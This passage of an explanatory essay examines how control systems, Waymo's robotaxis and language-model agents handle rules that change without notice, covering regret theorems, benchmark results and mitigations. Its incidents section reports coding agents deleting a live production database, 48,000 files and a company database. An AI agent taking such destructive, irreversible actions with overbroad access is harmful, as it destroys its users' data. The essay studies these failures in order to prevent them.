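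The agent still asks when its state is unfamiliar. Local generalisation now also has to apply to the dynamics, so that the mentor's action in a similar state leads to nearly the same next states. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R loses at most about TR in reward over T steps. Roughly, R limits the chance that the agent ends up somewhere worse than the mentor would, where it loses at most 1 per step. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step approaches zero.

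Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent with infinitely many possible states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. The new algorithm also asks fewer questions. When ten numbers describe each state, it asks about 530,000 questions in a million steps instead of 720,000, ignoring constant factors. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure perfectly how similar two states are.

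### When the mentor's answers are out of date

All of these guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor doesn't know about a change. Suppose the integrator's gain has flipped to −1 and the state is at 6. A mentor who still believes the gain is 1 recommends an action of −6, which takes the state to about 12 and breaks the machine. If the agent follows this recommendation, its regret is zero, because the mentor would have broken the machine too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application when there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

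Even a mentor who knows about the change may not be able to help, because the agent may not ask. If the agent has an old answer of −6 for a state of 6, the situation looks familiar, just as a road covered in black ice can look exactly as it did yesterday. The 2024 model allows risks to vary over time, but it fixes the mentor's policy and requires local generalisation to hold at every step, so the old answers must stay nearly as safe as before. A reversed gain breaks this assumption. The Golden Handcuffs agent has a similar weakness. If a mentor has often braked hard on that road, braking hard there again isn't unprecedented, unless the agent observes something that distinguishes the icy road from the dry one.

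Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study this problem in assistants that learn users' preferences. An assistant that has no information about a user's favourite drink can ask before fetching one. If it has high confidence that the user likes Coke, it won't ask, even after the user has switched to Sprite. Liang, Kruk and colleagues prove that when the agent is always confident and never uses feedback after acting, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the user corrects it after each mistake, it makes at most about one mistake per change in preference.

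Serving one wrong drink does little harm, but even one mistake is unacceptable if it breaks the machine. To catch a change before acting, the agent has to ask some questions even when it is confident. If it asks on a random tenth of its steps, it will still take nine actions on average between a change and its next question. The 2024 algorithm asks random questions at about this rate in a run of a million steps where each situation is described by one number. But it never discards old answers, so the new ones have to outweigh them.

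If someone announces the change, the agent can treat all the mentor's old answers as doubtful and ask before every risky action. The mentor may not keep up with the resulting burst of questions. The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but in an unstable system, the deviation keeps growing while the agent waits.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action, leading many of Waymo's driverless taxis to ask for help at once. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its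 deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The company recorded 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes that it classed as needing outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the company hasn't said how many crossings needed confirmation.

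*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency.

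Suspending the service didn't solve the problem immediately, because cars already on the road still had to be cleared. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing the following March, puts Waymo's staffing at 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. One operator for every 43 cars may be enough when cars run into trouble at different times. In a power cut, they all run into the same trouble at once, and even a small shortage of operators can cause long delays. If the operators can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, then after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes twelve minutes to reach the front of the queue. The theorems about asking for help limit how many questions one agent asks over a long run, but not how many agents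 ask at once.

The delay also matters more if the car waits in a bad place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits for help is very different from one that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other, so operators might have had to move them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately could struggle with this.

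The case shows that stopping to ask isn't always the safe choice, particularly when the agent's delay makes conditions worse for everyone else. It doesn't show that the cars should have crossed without asking, because no published figures compare the risk of crossing without confirmation with the harm done by waiting.

Waymo has since changed how its cars get help in a power cut. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as having lost power. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager told the hearing that cars at dark lights in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance. One answer can therefore replace thousands, but a wrong answer would affect every car in the region, and the right answer can vary between junctions. On the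 night of the power cut, police were directing traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop would have been a mistake.

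## How language-model agents behave when hidden rules change

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as editing files or calling web services, and reads the results before choosing again. The rules it relies on can change without notice. For example, a new version of a library may change what a function does, while a coding agent still calls the function the way it learned in training. If the call fails, the agent has to decide whether to try again, look for the cause or do something else.

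Much of the control problem carries over to language-model agents. The state is the contents of the files, databases and web pages the agent works with, and the dynamics are what its commands do to them. A tool update can change the dynamics, new permissions change the available actions, and new user preferences change the loss. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds changes in what the agent can observe and in what its commands mean.

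The agent holds its beliefs in the model's weights and in its context. The weights hold habits from training and usually stay fixed while the agent works. The context holds whatever the agent has learned since then. It is the text the model reads before each action, including earlier commands, results and notes. Run and Ding point out that more context usually means more evidence if the rules are fixed, but after a change some of that evidence is out of date. The agent can't simply delete the outdated evidence, because it may become useful again if the old rules return.

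An agent that condenses its context into notes risks incomplete learning caused by the notes themselves. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one game, after a combination of ingredients failed, the agent's memory system wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Keeping full records of past games avoids this problem but did not always score higher. With the model Kimi K3, full records averaged 48.0, the same as one method that wrote down lessons and higher than another, which averaged 40.4. With Claude Opus 5, the method that had tied with full records did better than them, by 51.3 to 48.2.

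The analogy with control is weaker where the theory depends on numbers. The integrator agent can calculate the value of a probe from its estimate, variance and loss function, but a language-model agent usually has none of these. It can state how confident it is, but that figure may not match how often it is right. A cautious controller can also halve its action, whereas a software agent can't scale down an action such as deleting a database. To be cautious, it has to choose a different action, preferably one it can undo.

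### AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 test tasks set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each task, the agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses one of four responses of increasing strength. In a security task, for instance, the numbers might describe a suspicious login, and the responses might range from ignoring it to locking the account.

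A hidden rule uses some of the numbers to determine how strong the response should be. It may add up the evidence, require all of several conditions, require any one of them, or go through the numbers in order of priority. The agent knows these four types of rule exist, but not which type applies or which numbers matter.

The cases arrive in small batches. Before each batch, the agent decides how many probes to make, if any. In each probe, it makes up a case and sees how well each of the four responses would score. At some point the rule changes without notice. One number that mattered no longer does, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. By default, the scored cases and the agent's responses disappear from its context after each batch, so it keeps detailed records only of its probes. It still sees its scores and can notice from them that something has changed.

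Calibrated accuracy is 0 for responding at random and 100 for always giving the best response, with partial credit for responses that are nearly as good. The score for recognizing the change also runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the agent misses real changes or reports false ones.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per task | Old probes repeated after the change | Recognition of the change |
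|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

The eight models don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's models, so other agents may do better than the best score here.

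Two of the models performed close to random even before the change. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after it. They then partly recovered, but over the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change.

Unlike the agent in the bandit example, which had no sign that an abandoned option had improved, these agents saw their scores fall, yet they often failed to act on it. In 36.3 per cent of the tasks that allowed the comparison, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna the figure was 65.6 per cent.

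Agents were worse at noticing a reversed effect than a replaced number. In 17.7 per cent of tasks, they correctly identified which number dropped out and which replaced it but missed the reversal, while in 4.1 per cent they identified the reversal but not the replacement. This is partly because an agent can report a reversal only if it gets the direction right both before and after the change. The pattern is still worrying, because a reversed effect can turn an agent's corrections into errors, as in the integrator and the wood-chip refiner.

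### More probes or better probes

Wang, Lai and colleagues tested three variations to find out what limited the agents' performance. Calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points when the rule never changed, and by 9.4 points when the scored cases stayed in the context, so that evidence built up without probing. Requiring a minimum number of probes before every batch raised the number of different probes from 33.9 to 53.8 per task, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points.

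The agents seem to have struggled because they chose uninformative probes. Forcing them to make more probes didn't help, so the problem probably wasn't just that they made too few. Giving them good evidence helped a lot, which suggests they could work out a rule from it.

For example, suppose the score depends on a single number x, and is x before the change and −x after it. A probe at x = 0 scores 0 under both rules, however often the agent repeats it, while a single probe at x = 1 tells them apart. The shop that charged the uninformative price had the same problem, and staying open longer didn't help. Forced exploration works in a simple bandit because any test of an abandoned option gives information about that option, but in AdaExploreBench the agent also has to design the test.

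This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark didn't measure how informative the probes were. Unlike the agents' probes, the supplied evidence came from the same kinds of cases that determined the score, and it kept arriving after the change, so the agent received contradictory data without having to look for it. These differences may account for some of the 9.4 points. The forced-probe result may not apply to the best agents. Its starting figure of 33.9 probes equals the average for the six models other than Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, which suggests those two didn't take part.

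Supplied evidence can also become outdated. Qwen3.8 27B did worse with supplied evidence than without it, and it reduced its own probing more than any other model did. It may have relied on old cases without checking whether they still held.

Repeating an earlier probe is informative because it shows whether the answer has changed. Within a given model, recognition of the change tended to be better on tasks with more repeated probes, though the correlation was a modest 0.37. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated more probes than Gemini 3.8 Flash and recognised the changes less well, so the models may also differ in how well they interpret the results.

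Probes in AdaExploreBench can't break anything and don't count towards the score, so an agent that makes few of them can't be avoiding harm. For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent that probes freely here would hold back if a probe could delete a customer's records.

### Experiments on testing and abandoning rules

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent something closer to the explicit belief of control theory. The agent writes down what it learns as rules of the form "under this condition, this action has this result". It can't use a new rule in its plans until the rule has passed enough independent tests, with different objects and on different occasions. If later results contradict the rule, the agent narrows it or stops using it.

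The agent gets some evidence from its ordinary actions. It can also run an experiment, but only if the outcome could change a decision it has to make, no established rule already answers the question, and it can carry out the set-up. The first condition is a rough version of the value of information. Before the experiment, the agent fixes which results would support the rule being tested and which would refute it. Experiments take steps that the agent could have used for its task.

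The main test of changing rules uses a small simulated world with two rooms, a locked door, three keys and a box. For the first 20 episodes only the blue key opens the door, and for the next 20 only the green one does. The red key matches the door's colour but never works. In one version, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut. In another, the key only unlocks the door, which the agent must then push open with empty hands. A third version has fewer surprises. The table shows success rates for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after the working key changes.

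| Agent | Door must be shut: before | After | Door needs a push: before | After | Fewer surprises: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| WorldEvolver, an earlier learning method | 0% | 0% | 7% | 17% | 20% | 27% |
| EvoBelief | 62% | 95% | 78% | 82% | 83% | 78% |

EvoBelief's success rate in the first version rose after the change, probably because it had spent many early episodes on experiments and most of what it had learned still applied. It only had to find the new key. The first two versions used the same random settings as the method's development, but EvoBelief also succeeded in 69.6 per cent of episodes on new settings, compared with 1.3 per cent without learned rules.

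Without active experiments, the agent never gathered enough evidence for the rules it needed and did no better than an agent with no learned rules. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with fixed rules, EvoBelief learned mostly from ordinary actions and raised the success rate from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent with the same model. Whether a software agent needs to experiment therefore depends on what its ordinary actions reveal, as in linear control.

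A wrong key only wastes a few of this agent's steps. Wang, Yuan and colleagues note that experiments in real systems can be costly or irreversible and would need explicit risk limits or human approval. Random outcomes would also require statistical tests instead of a simple count of successes.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that stops testing too soon. They adapted an experiment from child psychology in which a machine lights up when someone places certain objects on it. The agent must work out which objects matter, and whether the machine needs all of them or any one. It can submit its answer at any time. After the agent has lit the machine a set number of times, the rule changes without notice.

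The study included 1,085 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the hardest version, objects A and B light up a machine at first, but later it needs C, D and E together. One agent used the plain model. A second followed a fixed procedure of testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the conclusion. A third also had monitors, including one that signaled when a rule seemed to have stopped working. Each agent had 50 trials.

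| Agent | Answered just after the change | Correct, if it tested further after the change | Correct in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 14% | 73% | 70% |
| With procedure | 28% | 94% | 68% |
| With procedure and monitors | 6% | 95% | 90% |

Every agent that answered just after the change gave the old rule, which was wrong. No agent that went on to light the machine under the new rule gave the old answer, so in this task the agents did give up a rule when they saw evidence against it. They failed because they stopped testing after confirming the old rule a few times. The procedure led agents to the change more often, which made this failure more likely, but it also helped those that kept testing find the new rule.

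The monitor's role is less clear. Alderete and colleagues say that it prevented early answers by detecting the change. But they also say these answers came before any evidence of the change, when the monitor had nothing to detect. It may instead have led the agent to test more. The difference in early answers between the plain model (14 per cent) and the agent with monitors (6 per cent) could also be chance. The monitors did not help in a version where the correct objects lit the machine only 70 per cent of the time, so that an agent had to distinguish bad luck from a wrong rule.

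Distinguishing bad luck from a changed rule is the subject of Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Their agents play a game in which a key normally opens a chest 80 per cent of the time. In a small share v of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and a hammer always does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

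v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

If v is 5 per cent, the probability that the lock has changed is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. With one attempt left, the key's probability of success is 0.8 times the probability that the lock is unchanged, so the hammer is the better choice once the probability of a change exceeds 44 per cent. The agent should try the key twice and then use the hammer.

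Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The games came from a player that switched to the hammer with the probability given by the formula. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for winning, they made the best choice more often in both cases, choosing the hammer 10 per cent of the time after one failure and 77 per cent after two.

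However, when the player in the training games switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning made the hammer even rarer, because the key kept earning reward and training included almost no successes with the hammer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch. The earlier failures were therefore due to incomplete learning during training, which leaves the agent with a habit of persisting when it should switch.

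The models had at most 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and the game's language had only 108 words and symbols. The experiment also measured decisions when only one useful attempt remained, so the agents had no reason to try something just to gain information. It therefore shows how training affects an agent's response to evidence it already has, but not how training affects its search for more.

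### Incidents with deployed agents

In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's database after mistaking the live system for a test copy. Backups restored only part of the data. The rules hadn't changed, but the agent acted on a mistaken belief about its environment that it could have checked.

A read-only check would probably have saved the database. Before running the command, the agent could have looked up which database it was connected to, and perhaps how many records it held and when someone last changed them. Such a check, which control theory would call a probe, takes seconds and alters nothing.

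In the second case, the information really was out of date. Amazon stated in 2026 that one of several recent outages of its shopping site and app involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. How far AI contributed to the outages as a whole is disputed (Fortune, 2026). According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

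Rereading the wiki wouldn't have helped, because the error came from the wiki. The tool or the engineer would have had to compare the wiki with the live system. Amazon hasn't published enough detail to tell whether a simple look at the current settings would have exposed the error. A useful check has to examine the system itself, since reading three documents copied from the same old source provides no more evidence than reading one.

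An agent also has to check for the right information. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that points to another folder, so a deletion that follows it can reach files stored somewhere else. A plain list of folder names might not show this risk, so the agent would need a list showing where each folder leads.

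Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Nobody can count on stopping such a mistake halfway, so the check has to happen before the agent runs the command.

For some failures, better information about the environment isn't the main remedy. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon points to misconfigured access controls and says that changes to live systems now require review by a colleague. An agent with too much access can do damage even if it knows exactly which environment it is in. This may also be partly true of the database case, which SecurityLab describes as a lesson in the consequences of unlimited permissions.

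### Deciding what to check

Because an agent can't check everything before every action, Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a way to choose what to check. Their agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. Before each action, it gives every belief four scores between 0 and 1, for its importance to the task, its relevance to the planned action, the time since the last check and the agent's uncertainty. It adds up each belief's scores and checks the belief with the highest total, if that total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget. Each check takes one step.

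Suppose an agent is about to delete some records. Its belief that it is connected to the test database scores 1 for importance and 1 for relevance. It also scores 0.8 for time since the last check, which was eight steps ago, and 0.05 for uncertainty, because the agent is 95 per cent confident. The total is 2.85. A belief about an unrelated file might score 0.2, 0, 1 and 0.5 on the same four measures, for a total of 1.7. The agent therefore checks the database first. If it had used uncertainty alone, it would have checked the file first.

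A change does the most damage when it affects something the agent is sure about. The method's scores are only a rough substitute for the value of information, because they give all four factors the same weight and don't directly count how bad a mistake would be or whether anyone could undo it. In three simulated environments, the method left agents with more accurate beliefs than agents that never checked. Song and Cai distinguish accurate beliefs from success at the task, since every check uses a step the agent could have used for the task.

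Even a well-chosen check can return a wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation misnames one search filter, so the catalogue ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The answer looks normal, and asking again gives the same number. In an experiment by Kraishan, cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit error messages.

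A better check tests for a property that every correct answer must have. If the catalogue finds 500 samples that meet the first condition, 500 that meet both, and 500 that meet the first but not the second, the second filter can't be working, because the last two counts should add up to the first. This check takes extra queries, and someone has to think of the property first.

A read-only check shows the agent the state of the system, but not what its next action will do. In the integrator, watching the state never reveals the gain. An agent can read the name of a database, but can't learn from it whether an update has made the delete command erase the backups too. It might find this in the documentation, if that is current. Otherwise it has to try the command somewhere.

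### Trying an action safely

The simplest trial is a small action that the agent can undo, such as changing one record before changing all of them. It shows how the real system currently responds, but it can miss a rare problem. If a change damages 1 per cent of records, a trial on 20 randomly chosen records has an 82 per cent chance of missing the problem, and even a trial on 300 has a 5 per cent chance. The agent must also be right that it can undo the action. Even if it restores an old value from a copy, it can't take back an email to a customer that the change triggered.

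A sandbox is a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, so an agent can try irreversible actions there. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes agents that explore an environment before they have a task, write a summary of what they found, and use it when the task arrives. A sandbox would suit this exploration, but if the live system has changed and the copy hasn't, the agent will confirm an old rule and trust it more. A summary written before a change also won't reflect that change, which is a weakness of any method that explores first and then stops. An agent can also mistake the live system for the sandbox, as happened in the July incident, so it is safer if the sandbox agent has no password for the live system.

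In a dry run, the real system reports what a command would do without executing it, so an agent can learn almost as much as it would by running the command. If the agent expects to delete 12 files and the preview lists 48,000, it can stop. But not every tool offers a preview, and a preview can leave out side effects in other systems. Someone may also change the data between the preview and the command, so the tool can refuse to run if the current state no longer matches the preview.

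The people who change a system can also tell the agent about the change. This helps the agent know which beliefs to doubt before acting on them, and can prompt it to ask a person before its next risky action. Software can easily detect some changes without an announcement. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests agents on tools with renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. For the main model in the study, a program that validates each call could detect most of the remaining failures. Such validation works for changes in a tool's form, but it can miss changes in how the tool behaves when its form stays the same.

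Being too sensitive to change is also a problem, as it was for bandit algorithms that restart after every alarm. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents a test set for systems that maintain an agent's stored procedures. It covers eight kinds of change, such as moved web addresses and new login methods, and deliberately includes changes that don't affect the procedure. A system that raises an alarm for every edited line would fail on those changes.

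The agent itself can also change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies that host language models may update a model's weights or safety rules while the model's web address stays the same. It proposes that users run a fixed set of tests on each update and block it if the results fall below their standards. To check for unannounced updates, users would have to run the tests on a schedule. The tests also cover only the behaviour that someone thought to include, so a new habit may first appear in a situation they don't cover.
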